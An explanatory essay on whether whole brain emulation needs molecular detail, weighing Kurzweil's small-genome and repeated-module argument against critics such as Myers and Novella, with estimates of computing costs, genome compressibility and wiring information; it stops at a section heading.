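# Can a Brain Be Emulated Without Molecular Detail? The Small-Genome and Repeated-Structure Argument

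## What is claimed and the terms needed to judge it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model so that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Later work still starts from the plan that Sandberg and Bostrom set out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that this is a few decades away.

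People disagree about that date, and about whether there will ever be one, largely because they disagree about how much detail a model of the brain needs. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and each depends on chemical reactions among a vast number of molecules. If a model has to follow those molecules one by one, no foreseeable computer will run it. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, is the best-known advocate of the view that it does not have to. His reason is that the brain grows from a small genome and repeats its structures many times. Critics reply that a small genome does not simplify the interactions that follow from it. The two sides often use "simple", "design" and "emulate" in different senses, so these terms need to be defined first.

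### Neurons, genes and bits

A neuron is a nerve cell that passes signals to other cells. At rest, its inside is electrically negative relative to the outside. Input lets in positive ions (charged atoms), and once the voltage reaches a threshold of about −55 millivolts, the neuron fires (Dana Foundation, 2023). A brief electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, to a synapse, the junction with the next neuron. There the axon releases neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross a tiny gap and attach to receptor proteins on the receiving cell. This can open ion channels, pores in the cell's membrane, and the ions that rush in make the second neuron more likely to fire. Other synapses make firing less likely (Neuroscientifically Challenged).

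A modeller can record a spike as just a time, but proteins and their concentrations determine whether the spike happens. The dispute is over whether a model must represent this chemistry explicitly or can replace it with a few numbers per synapse.

The instructions for growing a brain are in DNA, a long double strand made of four kinds of units called bases, written A, C, G and T. Each base on one strand pairs with a base on the other to form a base pair. One copy of the human genome, the full set of DNA, has about 3 billion base pairs, according to *Base Pair*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a working product, usually a protein.

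A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two such answers pick out one letter from four, so a base pair carries at most two bits. It may carry less, because repetitive text can be compressed. For example, "Print AB a million times" is far shorter than the two million letters it produces. The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest instructions that produce it, given a fixed interpreter. The interpreter is whatever turns the instructions into the result, such as an English reader for the printing instruction, or the cell, the embryo and their surroundings for a genome.

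### Emulation and simulation

Many writers use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, follow Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing them. A simulation matches its target's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it need not reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

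Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but it would still be only a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine which brain produced it, since a great many different brains could have written the same pages. Max Schons, who led the report, told the Allen Institute that language models in general are brain simulators of a sort, because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

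Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let a system have an internal state x(t) that changes under an input I by a rule f, and let a second rule g turn the state into an output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with state X and rules F and G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once the model's states are matched one to one with the system's.

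No brain model could meet this standard if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, in which case the smallest difference in starting state grows until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model only does things the original might have done.

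An emulation reproduces a system at a chosen level, so leaving out molecules does not by itself turn it into a simulation. A program that emulates an old computer, for example, reproduces the processor and memory but not the currents in the circuits, and it is still considered an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for brain emulation that do not mention individual molecules. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses (a connectome), distinguish cell types, run at the time scale of spikes, and use at least point neurons, which add up their inputs at a single point and ignore the cell's branches. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and its faithfulness has to be measured separately.

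### Levels of detail and what they cost

The level of detail of a model is the smallest kind of part that it represents separately, such as a brain region, a neuron, a piece of a neuron, or a molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, and for eight of them they estimate what a computer would need to emulate a human brain in real time. They measure computing in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

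| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network populations | average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking neurons | the firing of each neuron, the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | ion channels, currents and voltages in pieces of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10^25 | 10^6 |
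| Proteome | also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| States of protein complexes | also how proteins have assembled | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| Distribution of complexes | also where in the cell they sit | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Single molecules | the position and motion of each molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

Each estimate multiplies the number of parts by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. The electrophysiology estimate divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments, with a thousand operations per update and ten thousand updates a second, which gives 10^22 operations a second. The single-molecule estimate uses 10^25 molecules, a thousand operations per update, and 10^15 updates a second. The number of parts is 10^10 times larger than in the electrophysiology estimate, and the update rate is 10^11 times higher. Slightly more than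 half of the extra computation, counted in powers of ten, therefore comes from following events that last a millionth of a billionth of a second.

These estimates date from 2008 and are rough. Sandberg and Bostrom call them "quite debatable", and the spiking row's total is ten times lower than its own factors imply if each of the 10^15 connections needs the ten operations allotted to it. An error of that size hardly matters when the column spans twenty-eight powers of ten. Their predicted dates have held up less well. They extrapolated from supercomputer trends that a million dollars would buy enough processing for the spiking level in 2019, for electrophysiology in 2033 and for single molecules in 2111. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, now meets the table's figure for the spiking level, at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of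 such a system at $600 million.

On the 2008 figures, one El Capitan has the raw speed to simulate a human brain as spiking neurons. Simulating the brain's electrophysiology would take nearly six thousand such machines. Simulating its single molecules would take about 6 × 10^24, so that will not happen. Molecular detail is also a problem for systems much smaller than a brain. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover a few billionths of a second and reach only a few millionths on the best hardware, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider even a single neuron out of reach at that level for now. They quote the 2008 range as 10^15 to 10^30, which omits the single-molecule row, the most important one for a dispute about molecules.

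Their own estimate for a human-scale model is about 10^19 operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory, and they regard memory and the links between chips as tighter limits than arithmetic. The simplified models they use for such estimates leave out neuromodulation (chemical signalling that changes how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once), the brain's non-neuronal glial cells, and the long-term changes in synapses that would let the model form new memories. Heavy computing requirements give even people with no interest in emulation a reason to want coarse models. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of large-scale brain models, describes networks of spiking neurons as feasible at large sizes but computationally demanding and poorly suited to fitting to individual subjects.

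"Molecular detail" is ambiguous. A model at the metabolome level tracks how much of a neurotransmitter is present in each piece of a cell, but not the individual molecules. Someone who insists that chemistry matters may mean that an emulation needs this level, which takes 10^25 operations a second, or that it must track individual molecules, which takes 10^43. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants placed the necessary level somewhere from spiking neurons to the metabolome. Two thought that something coarser might be enough, and two thought that protein complexes might be needed, at least at first. These guesses are weak evidence about the brain, since they came from people who had accepted an invitation to discuss brain emulation, but they show that even sympathetic experts did not rule chemistry out.

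Two earlier estimates in the same roadmap show how much the choice affects the result. In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that the brain's computing elements might include its individual protein molecules, perhaps 10^17 of them, and estimated 10^23, five million times Kurzweil's figure. Counting proteins instead of connections accounts for a factor of a thousand. The other factor of five thousand comes from the implied rates, about a million operations a second for each protein and 200 for each connection.

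### Scale separation

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Halving its volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure. We can predict this without knowing where any molecule is, because pressure is the combined effect of an enormous number of collisions whose individual differences average out. Physicists call this scale separation, meaning that behaviour at one level can be predicted without tracking the level below.

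A model can usually leave out small-scale detail when the small and large scales differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the laser, whose light can be modeled accurately without following the atoms that emit it, and the computer, whose logic operations do not depend on the fine detail of its electric currents. Their counterexample is turbulence, in which swirls of every size affect one another and no gap separates the scales. They conclude that large-scale prediction is then impossible without simulating the entire small scale. This is slightly overstated, because engineers get useful averages, such as the drag on a wing, from models that leave out the smallest swirls. Those models cannot predict the path of a particular swirl, so whether a coarse model is good enough depends partly on what one wants from it.

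Nobody yet knows whether the brain has a scale below which a model can leave out the detail. The roadmap assumes that at least one such cut-off exists somewhere between the atom and the whole brain, and acknowledges that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without one. One candidate is the synapse, where a simple rule for signal and strength might replace the detailed chemistry. Another is the step from single molecules to concentrations, where a model could track only the concentrations. A third, which the roadmap considers less likely, would let a model replace neurons with minicolumns, small vertical groups of cells in the cortex.

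Houweling and Brecht found in 2008 that stimulating one neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances can evidently affect behavior. This counts against averaging over groups of neurons. But any spiking model would represent the firing of a single neuron, so the finding leaves open whether anything smaller than a neuron needs to be modeled separately.

### Three claims that run together

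Arguments about the brain's simplicity tend to slide between three claims, and evidence for one of them may do very little for the others.

The most modest claim is that the brain's innate design is compact, meaning that it has a short description length. The innate design is what development fixes about a brain before experience changes it. Because this claim is about instructions, the size of the genome is directly relevant to it.

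A bolder claim is that a coarse model can reproduce general human abilities, such as seeing, learning, planning and talking, without reproducing any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a "species generic" emulation and require it to have the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity. This claim depends on scale separation, which a compact design does not guarantee. The basic equations of fluid flow fit on a line or two, but their brevity does not make turbulence easier to predict. Conversely, a coarse model might work well even if the design turned out to be long.

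Another claim is that a coarse model can reproduce one individual brain, so that its activity resembles that brain's more than any other's and it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. This depends on the learned state, meaning the connections, strengths and other settings that experience has left behind. Genes influence how a brain learns but do not contain what it has learned, so a scan would have to supply that information. The 8,000 terabytes in the spiking row of the table are information of this kind, with eight bytes for each of 10^15 connections. A list of connections may not be enough, however. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) characterises the state of the brain's network by its ion concentrations, receptor densities and patterns of phosphorylation, the chemical tags by which cells adjust their proteins.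 If some of a person's memories depend on settings like these, a model could have every general human ability and still not reproduce that person. At the workshop, John Fiala, whose scheme of levels the roadmap adapted, thought that capturing an individual would take at least spiking neurons, while others wanted electrophysiology.

One can consistently believe that the brain's design is compact and doubt that any coarse model will ever hold a particular person's memories. The small-genome argument infers from the compact design that a coarse model is enough, and this inference can be tested step by step. The first step is to count the information in the genome and in the wiring. The next questions are how much a short set of rules helps someone who has to build a working model, and whether the brain repeats itself as much as the argument requires. Simplifying the neuron bit by bit then shows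 at what point its output goes wrong, and measuring groups of neurons shows whether they interact in ways that pairs do not reveal. Finally, models of whole nervous systems can be compared with the animals themselves, since a mistake at any earlier step should show up there.

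## The argument from a small genome and its first critics

Kurzweil has argued from the size of the genome since at least 2001, usually in a few sentences addressed to someone who thinks the brain is too complicated to copy. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), he replied to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had written that if anything is a complex, chaotic phenomenon, people are. Kurzweil agreed, but did not see this as an obstacle.

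Kurzweil's reason, in the text on the website Edge, was that the brain grows from very little information. He put the raw genome at 800 million bytes, or 23 million with the redundancies removed, which he pointed out is less than Microsoft Word. Most of the redundancy he had in mind is repetition. For example, a sequence called Alu occurs 300,000 times by his later count, and a compressed file can store it once with a list of the places where it occurs. The adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Kurzweil estimated that the data on those connections alone would be a million times larger than the genome. He explained the difference by saying that the genome specifies processes that begin with much random wiring, which then organises itself as the person encounters the world.

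Kurzweil (2007) expanded on this in a talk, where he distinguished a mature person's brain from the brain's design. He thought that describing the mature brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes and that the design is a billion times simpler. His own estimates give a smaller ratio, between ten million and two hundred million, since he put the genome at 50 to 100 million bytes in the same talk. He added that his estimate for the mature brain might be low.

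In the talk, Kurzweil compared the genome to the description of a "recursive probabilistic fractal" and the brain to the fractal itself. A fractal is a pattern whose parts resemble the whole over a range of scales. It is recursive if a rule produces it by working repeatedly on its own results, and probabilistic if each repetition involves some chance. His example was the Mandelbrot set, an image that shows new detail however far one zooms in. Storing the image could take billions of bytes, but Kurzweil said that its design is "six letters long". He meant the rule z = z² + c. One starts with z at zero, repeatedly squares it and adds c, and colours in the point c if z does not grow without limit. This rule involves no chance, so the example illustrates the recursive part of his description but not the probabilistic part.

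Kurzweil also used the cerebellum as an example. This region helps to coordinate movement and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. According to Kurzweil, a few tens of thousands of bytes are enough to describe its design, which consists of four types of neuron arranged into one kind of module, repeated ten billion times with some random variation within set limits. In a 2010 letter he added the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he thought repeats a more complex, pattern-recognising module about a billion times. He acknowledged that the connections between modules contain information too, but said that their pattern is also highly redundant.

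### How 800 million bytes became a million lines of code

Kurzweil changed his figure for the compressed genome several times. In his contribution to *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he put it at 12 million bytes. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he raised it to between 30 and 100 million. The same range appears in an extract reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI* and in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly.

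| Year | Occasion | Compressed genome (million bytes) | Compression from 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Reply to Lanier | 23 | 35 to 1 |
| 2002 | *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* | 12 | 67 to 1 |
| 2005 | *The Singularity Is Near* | 30 to 100 | 27 to 1, down to 8 to 1 |
| 2007 | Talk | 50 to 100 | 16 to 1, down to 8 to 1 |
| 2010 | Talk and letter | 50 | 16 to 1 |

Kurzweil's 2002 figure is about half his 2001 figure, so he may have been counting only the brain's share, although the text refers to the genome. The printed versions also misstate the size of the uncompressed genome, as "eight hundred billion bytes" in 2002 and "a hundred billion bytes" in 2007. The correct size is six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which he normally rounds to 800 million.

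None of this weakens the argument much, because even the uncompressed genome would be more than a million times smaller than his estimate for the mature brain. The changes do suggest that no single compressed figure deserves much weight.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Kurzweil's talk at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, which Ganapati reported for *Wired* in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. Kurzweil started with the genome's 800 million bytes, compressed them to 50 million, and assigned about half of those to the brain. That left 25 million bytes, "or a million lines of code". Terry Sejnowski, who heads a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, told Ganapati he agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

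The last conversion allows 25 bytes per line, which is reasonable for a short line of program text. But it treats a byte of DNA as equivalent to a byte of program text, even though a cell interprets DNA and a computer interprets the program. A million lines would be the right figure for a programming language whose basic commands did everything a living embryo does with its DNA, but no such language exists.

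Kurzweil begins the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) with other evidence. He says a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when his 2005 book came out, and he points to the success of large language models. These opening pages do not mention the size of the genome.

### The step from a short design to a coarse model

Kurzweil also had reasons unrelated to the genome for thinking that a model can leave out molecules. He told Lanier that engineers need not model each neuron, because they can replace large clusters of neurons with algorithms that do the same job with much less computation. His main example was Lloyd Watts's software model of about fifteen regions of the human auditory system. Watts gave the model the tests that psychologists use to study human hearing, and according to Kurzweil its results were very similar to those of people. The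 model could pick out one voice from background noise. Kurzweil also mentioned a simulation of the cerebellum that had far fewer neurons than the real one but performed similarly to people on tests of skill learning.

Kurzweil also reasoned more generally from chemistry. Chemists can use its rules without going back to physics each time, and he expected the same of brain regions. In the extract from the 2005 book, he goes further and claims that the processing in a brain region is often simpler than the neurons that make it up. He compared this to a computer, where the equations for a single transistor are complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers.

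This is a claim of scale separation, and it has nothing to do with the genome. The evidence for it was also thin, because the hearing tests compare outputs. They can show that Watts had a good simulation but not that he had an emulation. Kurzweil himself said in 2007 that such results prove only that a model is "pretty good", not that it is perfect.

His computing estimates show how coarse a model he had in mind. In 2006 he estimated that recreating the functions of every brain region would take 10^14 to 10^16 calculations a second. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, that is about enough to simulate the average activity of groups of neurons, but far too little to simulate the firing of each neuron.

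Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. The genome contains the brain's innate design.
2. Without its redundancies, the genome comes to about 50 million bytes, and about half of them concern the brain.
3. The innate design therefore has a description length of about 25 million bytes, which is comparable to existing software.
4. The adult brain contains far more information because development repeats a few modules with random variation, and because experience then adjusts the connections.
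5. A modeller can substitute other random variation for the brain's own, and can supply experience by training the model.
6. Engineers can therefore write a program of manageable length that has general human abilities.
7. This program can represent groups of neurons by simpler algorithms, so it does not need to represent molecules.

The seventh line does not follow from the other six, which concern the length of the program rather than the size of the parts it has to track. The shortest program for a brain may be one that grows it from a fertilised egg, molecule by molecule. Such a program might fit on a memory stick, but no computer could run it. The missing premise is scale separation, which only studies of working brains can establish.

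The argument also has a smaller gap before the sixth line, because someone could know that a short program exists without knowing how to find it. Kurzweil's answer was that neuroscientists would find it by studying the brain region by region with better and better scanners. In 2006 he expected them to work out the principles of several hundred regions within about twenty years. That period is ending about now, and the Allen Institute still puts a simulation of the human brain a few decades away.

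### Myers's objection

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, responded to the *Wired* report the same month. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he wrote that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and some conditional logic that determines when cells use them, not the brain's design. The brain then develops through interactions among cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these. "The genome is not the program; it's the data", Myers wrote, and the program is the development of the organism. He concluded that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain out of his code.

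Myers gave two examples. RHEB is a small protein that activates one group of proteins and inhibits a closely related group, and through them regulates how much cells multiply. FABP7 is active in radial glia, a type of cell in the developing brain, and whether those cells produce it depends on signals from receptors on their surface. Biologists discovered both facts by experiment, and nobody could have calculated them from the DNA. Myers argued that simulating a brain would require complete knowledge of how such proteins work.

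His account of gene control has held up well. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) reports that human genes respond to many signals in combination, whereas bacterial genes often respond to a single one. The same regulatory protein can switch a gene on in one type of cell and suppress it in another. One of his asides is out of date, since computers can now predict the folded shape of most single proteins from their sequence. But predicting everything a protein does in a cell takes more than knowing its shape.

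Myers was less fair about the arithmetic. He wrote that Kurzweil would reduce RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, to about 12 bytes, and FABP7, with 132, to 8. He seems to have counted one byte per amino acid and divided by 16, the compression ratio for the whole genome. That ratio depends on sequences that occur hundreds of thousands of times, so a gene for a single protein would compress much less. The RHEB sequence corresponds to 552 base pairs, or 138 bytes before compression.

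A more serious problem is that both examples are mainly about growth. They show that predicting a brain from its DNA would be extraordinarily hard, but someone who scans an adult brain does not have to make that prediction, because the brain has already developed. To use them against a coarse model, Myers needed to show that the adult brain's signals depend on proteins like RHEB in a way that a few numbers per synapse cannot capture. That may be true, but his post contains no evidence for it.

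### Kurzweil's reply and Novella's assessment

Kurzweil replied in the 2010 letter, which his critics quote at length. He corrected the headline, which gave one decade where he had said two. He said he had never proposed to derive a brain from the genome. The genome's size was one of several arguments that the brain's design is simpler than some theorists believed, and he said neuroscientists would still have to discover that design by studying brains. He wrote that the genome takes "a complex route to create a brain" but still limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment.

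In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers answered that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of the process it starts, because later interactions keep adding information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple, even though a perfect emulator of the processor would not include the game *Halo: Reach*.

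The two men were using "information" in different senses. Kurzweil meant description length. If a process has a fixed interpreter and no outside input, "run this seed" completely describes its output. The interactions along the way may be hopelessly difficult to follow, but however many there are, they do not make the description longer. In Kurzweil's sense, therefore, Myers was wrong that interactions add information, unless something enters from outside. Something does enter from outside in Myers's own analogy, since programmers wrote *Halo* and someone then installed it. In a brain, the counterpart of installed software is experience, which Kurzweil had already excluded from his limit. He had also told the Singularity Summit that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it.

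Steven Novella, a neurologist, criticized that exclusion in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He wrote that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, binocular vision needs input from both eyes, the motor system needs practice against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. The genome provides rules for laying out neurons, but these rules depend on feedback, so the finished design contains information that is not in the genome.

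This is a better objection than the one about seeds, but Kurzweil has a partial answer. Light, gravity and speech are available to everyone, and a modeller could supply them through cameras, microphones and a real or virtual body. But the 25 million bytes would then describe only something that can develop into a working brain when it receives the right input. A program of that kind has to reproduce how an infant's brain rewires itself, which is harder than reproducing what an adult's brain does.

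Novella also thought that Kurzweil had dismissed the connections too easily. He accepted that the brain repeats modules billions of times, but argued that each copy has its own meaningful pattern of links to other regions and to the body, so describing one module and writing "repeat" is not enough. The primary visual cortex is fairly regular because its neurons form a grid that corresponds to the field of view, but he considered it the easiest case and a poor guide to the regions that handle words or planning.

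By the end, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Kurzweil accepted that nobody can work out a brain's structure by reading its DNA and that a model needs training. Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but added that each pyramidal neuron (the cortex's main type of excitatory cell) is as unique as a snowflake. Novella expected computer models of the brain to succeed eventually and thought Myers had been too harsh, but he agreed more with Myers overall. He also wrote that no one was arguing that the brain's design is in the genome. This was too generous to Kurzweil, who had made exactly that claim in 2007.

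Kurzweil and Myers also had different goals in mind. Kurzweil told the Summit that the aim was to understand the brain's principles of operation, and not necessarily to build "a grand simulation". Myers wanted to know how uniform modules could ever reproduce Kurzweil's own brain. They cannot, but Kurzweil's genome argument does not cover the emulation of a particular person. Myers's more relevant claim, made almost in passing, was that even a generic human brain would not work if every pyramidal neuron were identical. Kurzweil's design does include variation between copies, so the two men's disagreement was over whether random variation is enough.

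### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote about how fast neuroscience could advance. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their article. They said that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains somehow, or building an equivalent from scratch. They did not expect the necessary understanding of the brain by 2045.

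Their reason was what they called the complexity brake. *The Pace Of Progress* (The Dish, 2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. Novella had made a similar point the year before. He wrote that reading the last tenth of the genome was no harder than reading the first, but that some problems become many times harder with each small improvement, so exponentially better tools could still produce slow progress. His example was speech recognition, which has since improved enormously, so progress that seems to have slowed for this reason may speed up again.

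Allen and Greaves also argued, in an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts function together. This example concerns the working animal, so it applies to someone with a perfect brain scan in a way that Myers's examples from development do not. It does not show how much detail the working model needs, however. A good simulation of flight has to include wing shape and muscle movement, but it can leave out feather chemistry.

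Kurzweil replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, since the article cited only an essay from 2001. On the variation between neurons, he again argued that the brain cannot have more design information than the genome. This rules out the idea that evolution specified every circuit individually, but it cannot settle whether the variation matters. Variation from chance or experience needs no instructions in the genome, and it may still affect what the brain does.

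### The counterargument in steps

The critics combined two arguments, which need separate answers. One is about how a brain develops:

1. The genome specifies molecules and the conditions under which cells make them. It does not list the parts of a brain.
2. The effect of a gene depends on other proteins, on neighbouring cells and on input from the body and the outside world.
3. Nobody can therefore work out the structure of a brain from its genome without following these interactions or examining the result.
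4. Some of the structure comes from outside the genome, so the genome's size does not limit the information in a working brain.

Kurzweil can accept all four points, because he proposed to examine the result and his limit applied only to the brain before it has experience. But he can no longer suggest that a million lines of code would amount to a mind.

The other argument is about how a brain works once it has developed:

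1. Neurons of the same type differ in their shape, their connections and their chemistry.
2. What a brain does depends on how these differing parts act together.
3. A coarse model that replaces them with uniform or randomly varied parts may therefore lose some of the brain's abilities.
4. The size of the genome gives no indication of how many of the differences a model can safely ignore.
5. A small genome is therefore no evidence that a coarse model will be enough.

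This argument is a direct objection to inferring from a short design that a coarse model is enough. The critics are right on the fourth point, since a short set of instructions can produce parts whose differences matter a great deal or hardly at all. But the third point is only that a coarse model *may* fail. Myers asserted that the differences between pyramidal neurons matter, but he cited no experiment in which removing those differences from a model made it stop working.

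## Counting the information in the genome and in the wiring

The small-genome argument compares the information in the genome with the information in the brain's wiring. Simple arithmetic gives a rough value for each and supports Kurzweil's main point that the genome is tiny by comparison. It doesn't support the way he derived his figure of 50 million bytes, though the figure is reasonable for another reason.

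### How far the genome compresses

The complete human genome sequence that geneticists published in 2022 has 3,117,292,120 bases. At two bits each, they take up 779 million bytes. Most cells also carry a second copy from the other parent, but it is so similar to the first that it adds very little information.

To get from there to 50 million bytes, the sequence would have to compress sixteenfold, to 0.13 bits per base. Nobody has come close to this without losing information. Pratas and Pinho (2023), in *JARVIS2*, ran a range of compression programs on the 2022 sequence. Gzip, a common compression tool, needed more than 779 million bytes, which is worse than writing two bits per base. The stronger general-purpose programs bzip2 and lzma got no lower than 1.658 bits per base. Pratas and Pinho's own program reached 1.395. It predicts each base from the ones before it, partly by finding an earlier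 stretch that matches the most recent bases and assuming the match will continue. Better predictions reduce the number of bits needed to record each base.

The next version of the program, which Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024) describe in *JARVIS3*, reduced the total to about 539 million bytes, or 1.38 bits per base. This was the benchmark's best result at the time, but it improved on the previous record by less than 1%. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* reports 1.47 bits per base from a small language model trained on the DNA of many species. That model came fourth in the same benchmark.

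The best of these results shrinks the genome by less than a third and is still eleven times Kurzweil's figure. It is only an upper limit, because there could be a shorter description that nobody has found. But researchers have been writing DNA compressors since 1993, and different methods now reach between 1.4 and 1.5 bits per base. The programs can also find more repetition where it exists. Pratas and Pinho's program compressed the cassava plant's genome, which is more redundant, to 0.725 bits per base.

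Kurzweil's example of the Alu sequence shows where his reasoning went wrong. An Alu sequence is about 300 bases long, so the 300,000 copies he cites would fill only 3% of the genome. Biologists now count about a million copies, but even those fill only about a tenth. The copies have also mutated, so a lossless description has to list how each one differs.

### How much of the genome matters

A lossless compressor has to record every base, but a description of the brain's design can leave out those that make no difference to the organism. Geneticists estimate how many bases matter by looking for evolutionary constraint. If a mutation at some position reduces the number of surviving offspring, natural selection tends to remove it, so the position changes less over time than it would by chance.

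Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for sequences without insertions or deletions in pairs of mammal genomes. They compared close relatives as well as distant ones, because functional sequences come and go during evolution and comparing only distant species misses the recent ones. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* found constraint at 3.1% of bases across primates and at 7.1% across a wider set of mammals. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* used a stricter test on 240 mammals and found 3.53% of bases constrained, but it also cites an estimate that about 13% are under some degree of constraint.

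In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied genetic differences between living people, because harmful variants tend to stay rare. They concluded that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9% of the noncoding genome, the part that doesn't code for proteins. Even in active enhancers, the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, they found that 91% of mutations had practically no effect on fitness.

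| Estimate | Share of the genome | Million bytes at 2 bits per base |
|---|---|---|
| 239 primates | 3.1% | 24 |
| 240 mammals, strict test | 3.53% | 25 |
| 240 mammals, looser test | 7.1% | 55 |
| Di and colleagues, living people | 7 to 9% (noncoding only) | 55 to 70 |
| Rands and colleagues | 8.2% | 64 |
| 240 mammals, any constraint | about 13% | 101 |

Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is 6.4% of the genome, well within this range. It is therefore a defensible estimate of how much of the genome matters, but not of how much the genome can be compressed.

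Nobody can write out those 50 million bytes yet. Di and colleagues cite another estimate, from 240 mammals, that 10.7% of the genome is under constraint, but comparisons between species can reliably identify fewer than 40% of the constrained positions. The estimates also cover the whole body, and they would miss a mutation that changed how someone thinks without affecting how many children they had. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a study of worms, raises the possibility that some stretches tolerate changed letters but not a changed length, because they keep two control regions the right distance apart. This would make more of the genome functional, but it would hardly change the number of bytes, since recording a length takes only a few.

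### How long a list of the wiring would be

The simplest way to write down a brain's wiring is to number the neurons and list the targets of each one. It takes about 36 bits to name one neuron out of 86 billion. With 10^14 synapses, the list needs 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or 450 trillion bytes, not counting the strength of each synapse. That is about 580,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome and nine million times Kurzweil's estimate of 50 million bytes.

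In *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, De Domenico (2025) gets a larger figure of 1.3 × 10^16 bits because he uses standard 64-bit numbers. He also considers a table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons, which would take 10^22 bits. A list of connections is much shorter than this table because only about one pair in 70 million is connected.

The gap between the information in the genome and in the wiring list is called the genomic bottleneck, and De Domenico puts it at six orders of magnitude. The calculation with 36-bit numbers gives a slightly smaller gap, but it would reach six orders with 10^15 connections, the number Sandberg and Bostrom used.

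One can shorten the list without knowing anything about the brain's design. The order in which it names a neuron's targets carries no information, and omitting it saves about nine bits per synapse. Neurons also connect mainly to their neighbours. If each one chose its roughly 1,200 targets from the nearest million cells, the list would need about 11 bits per synapse, or 140 trillion bytes in total, which is still 180,000 times the size of the genome.

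The genome produces brains even though it is too small to list their connections. It must therefore store rules by which each neuron makes connections, as De Domenico explains. Kurzweil said much the same in 2001.

### The same sums for a worm and a fly

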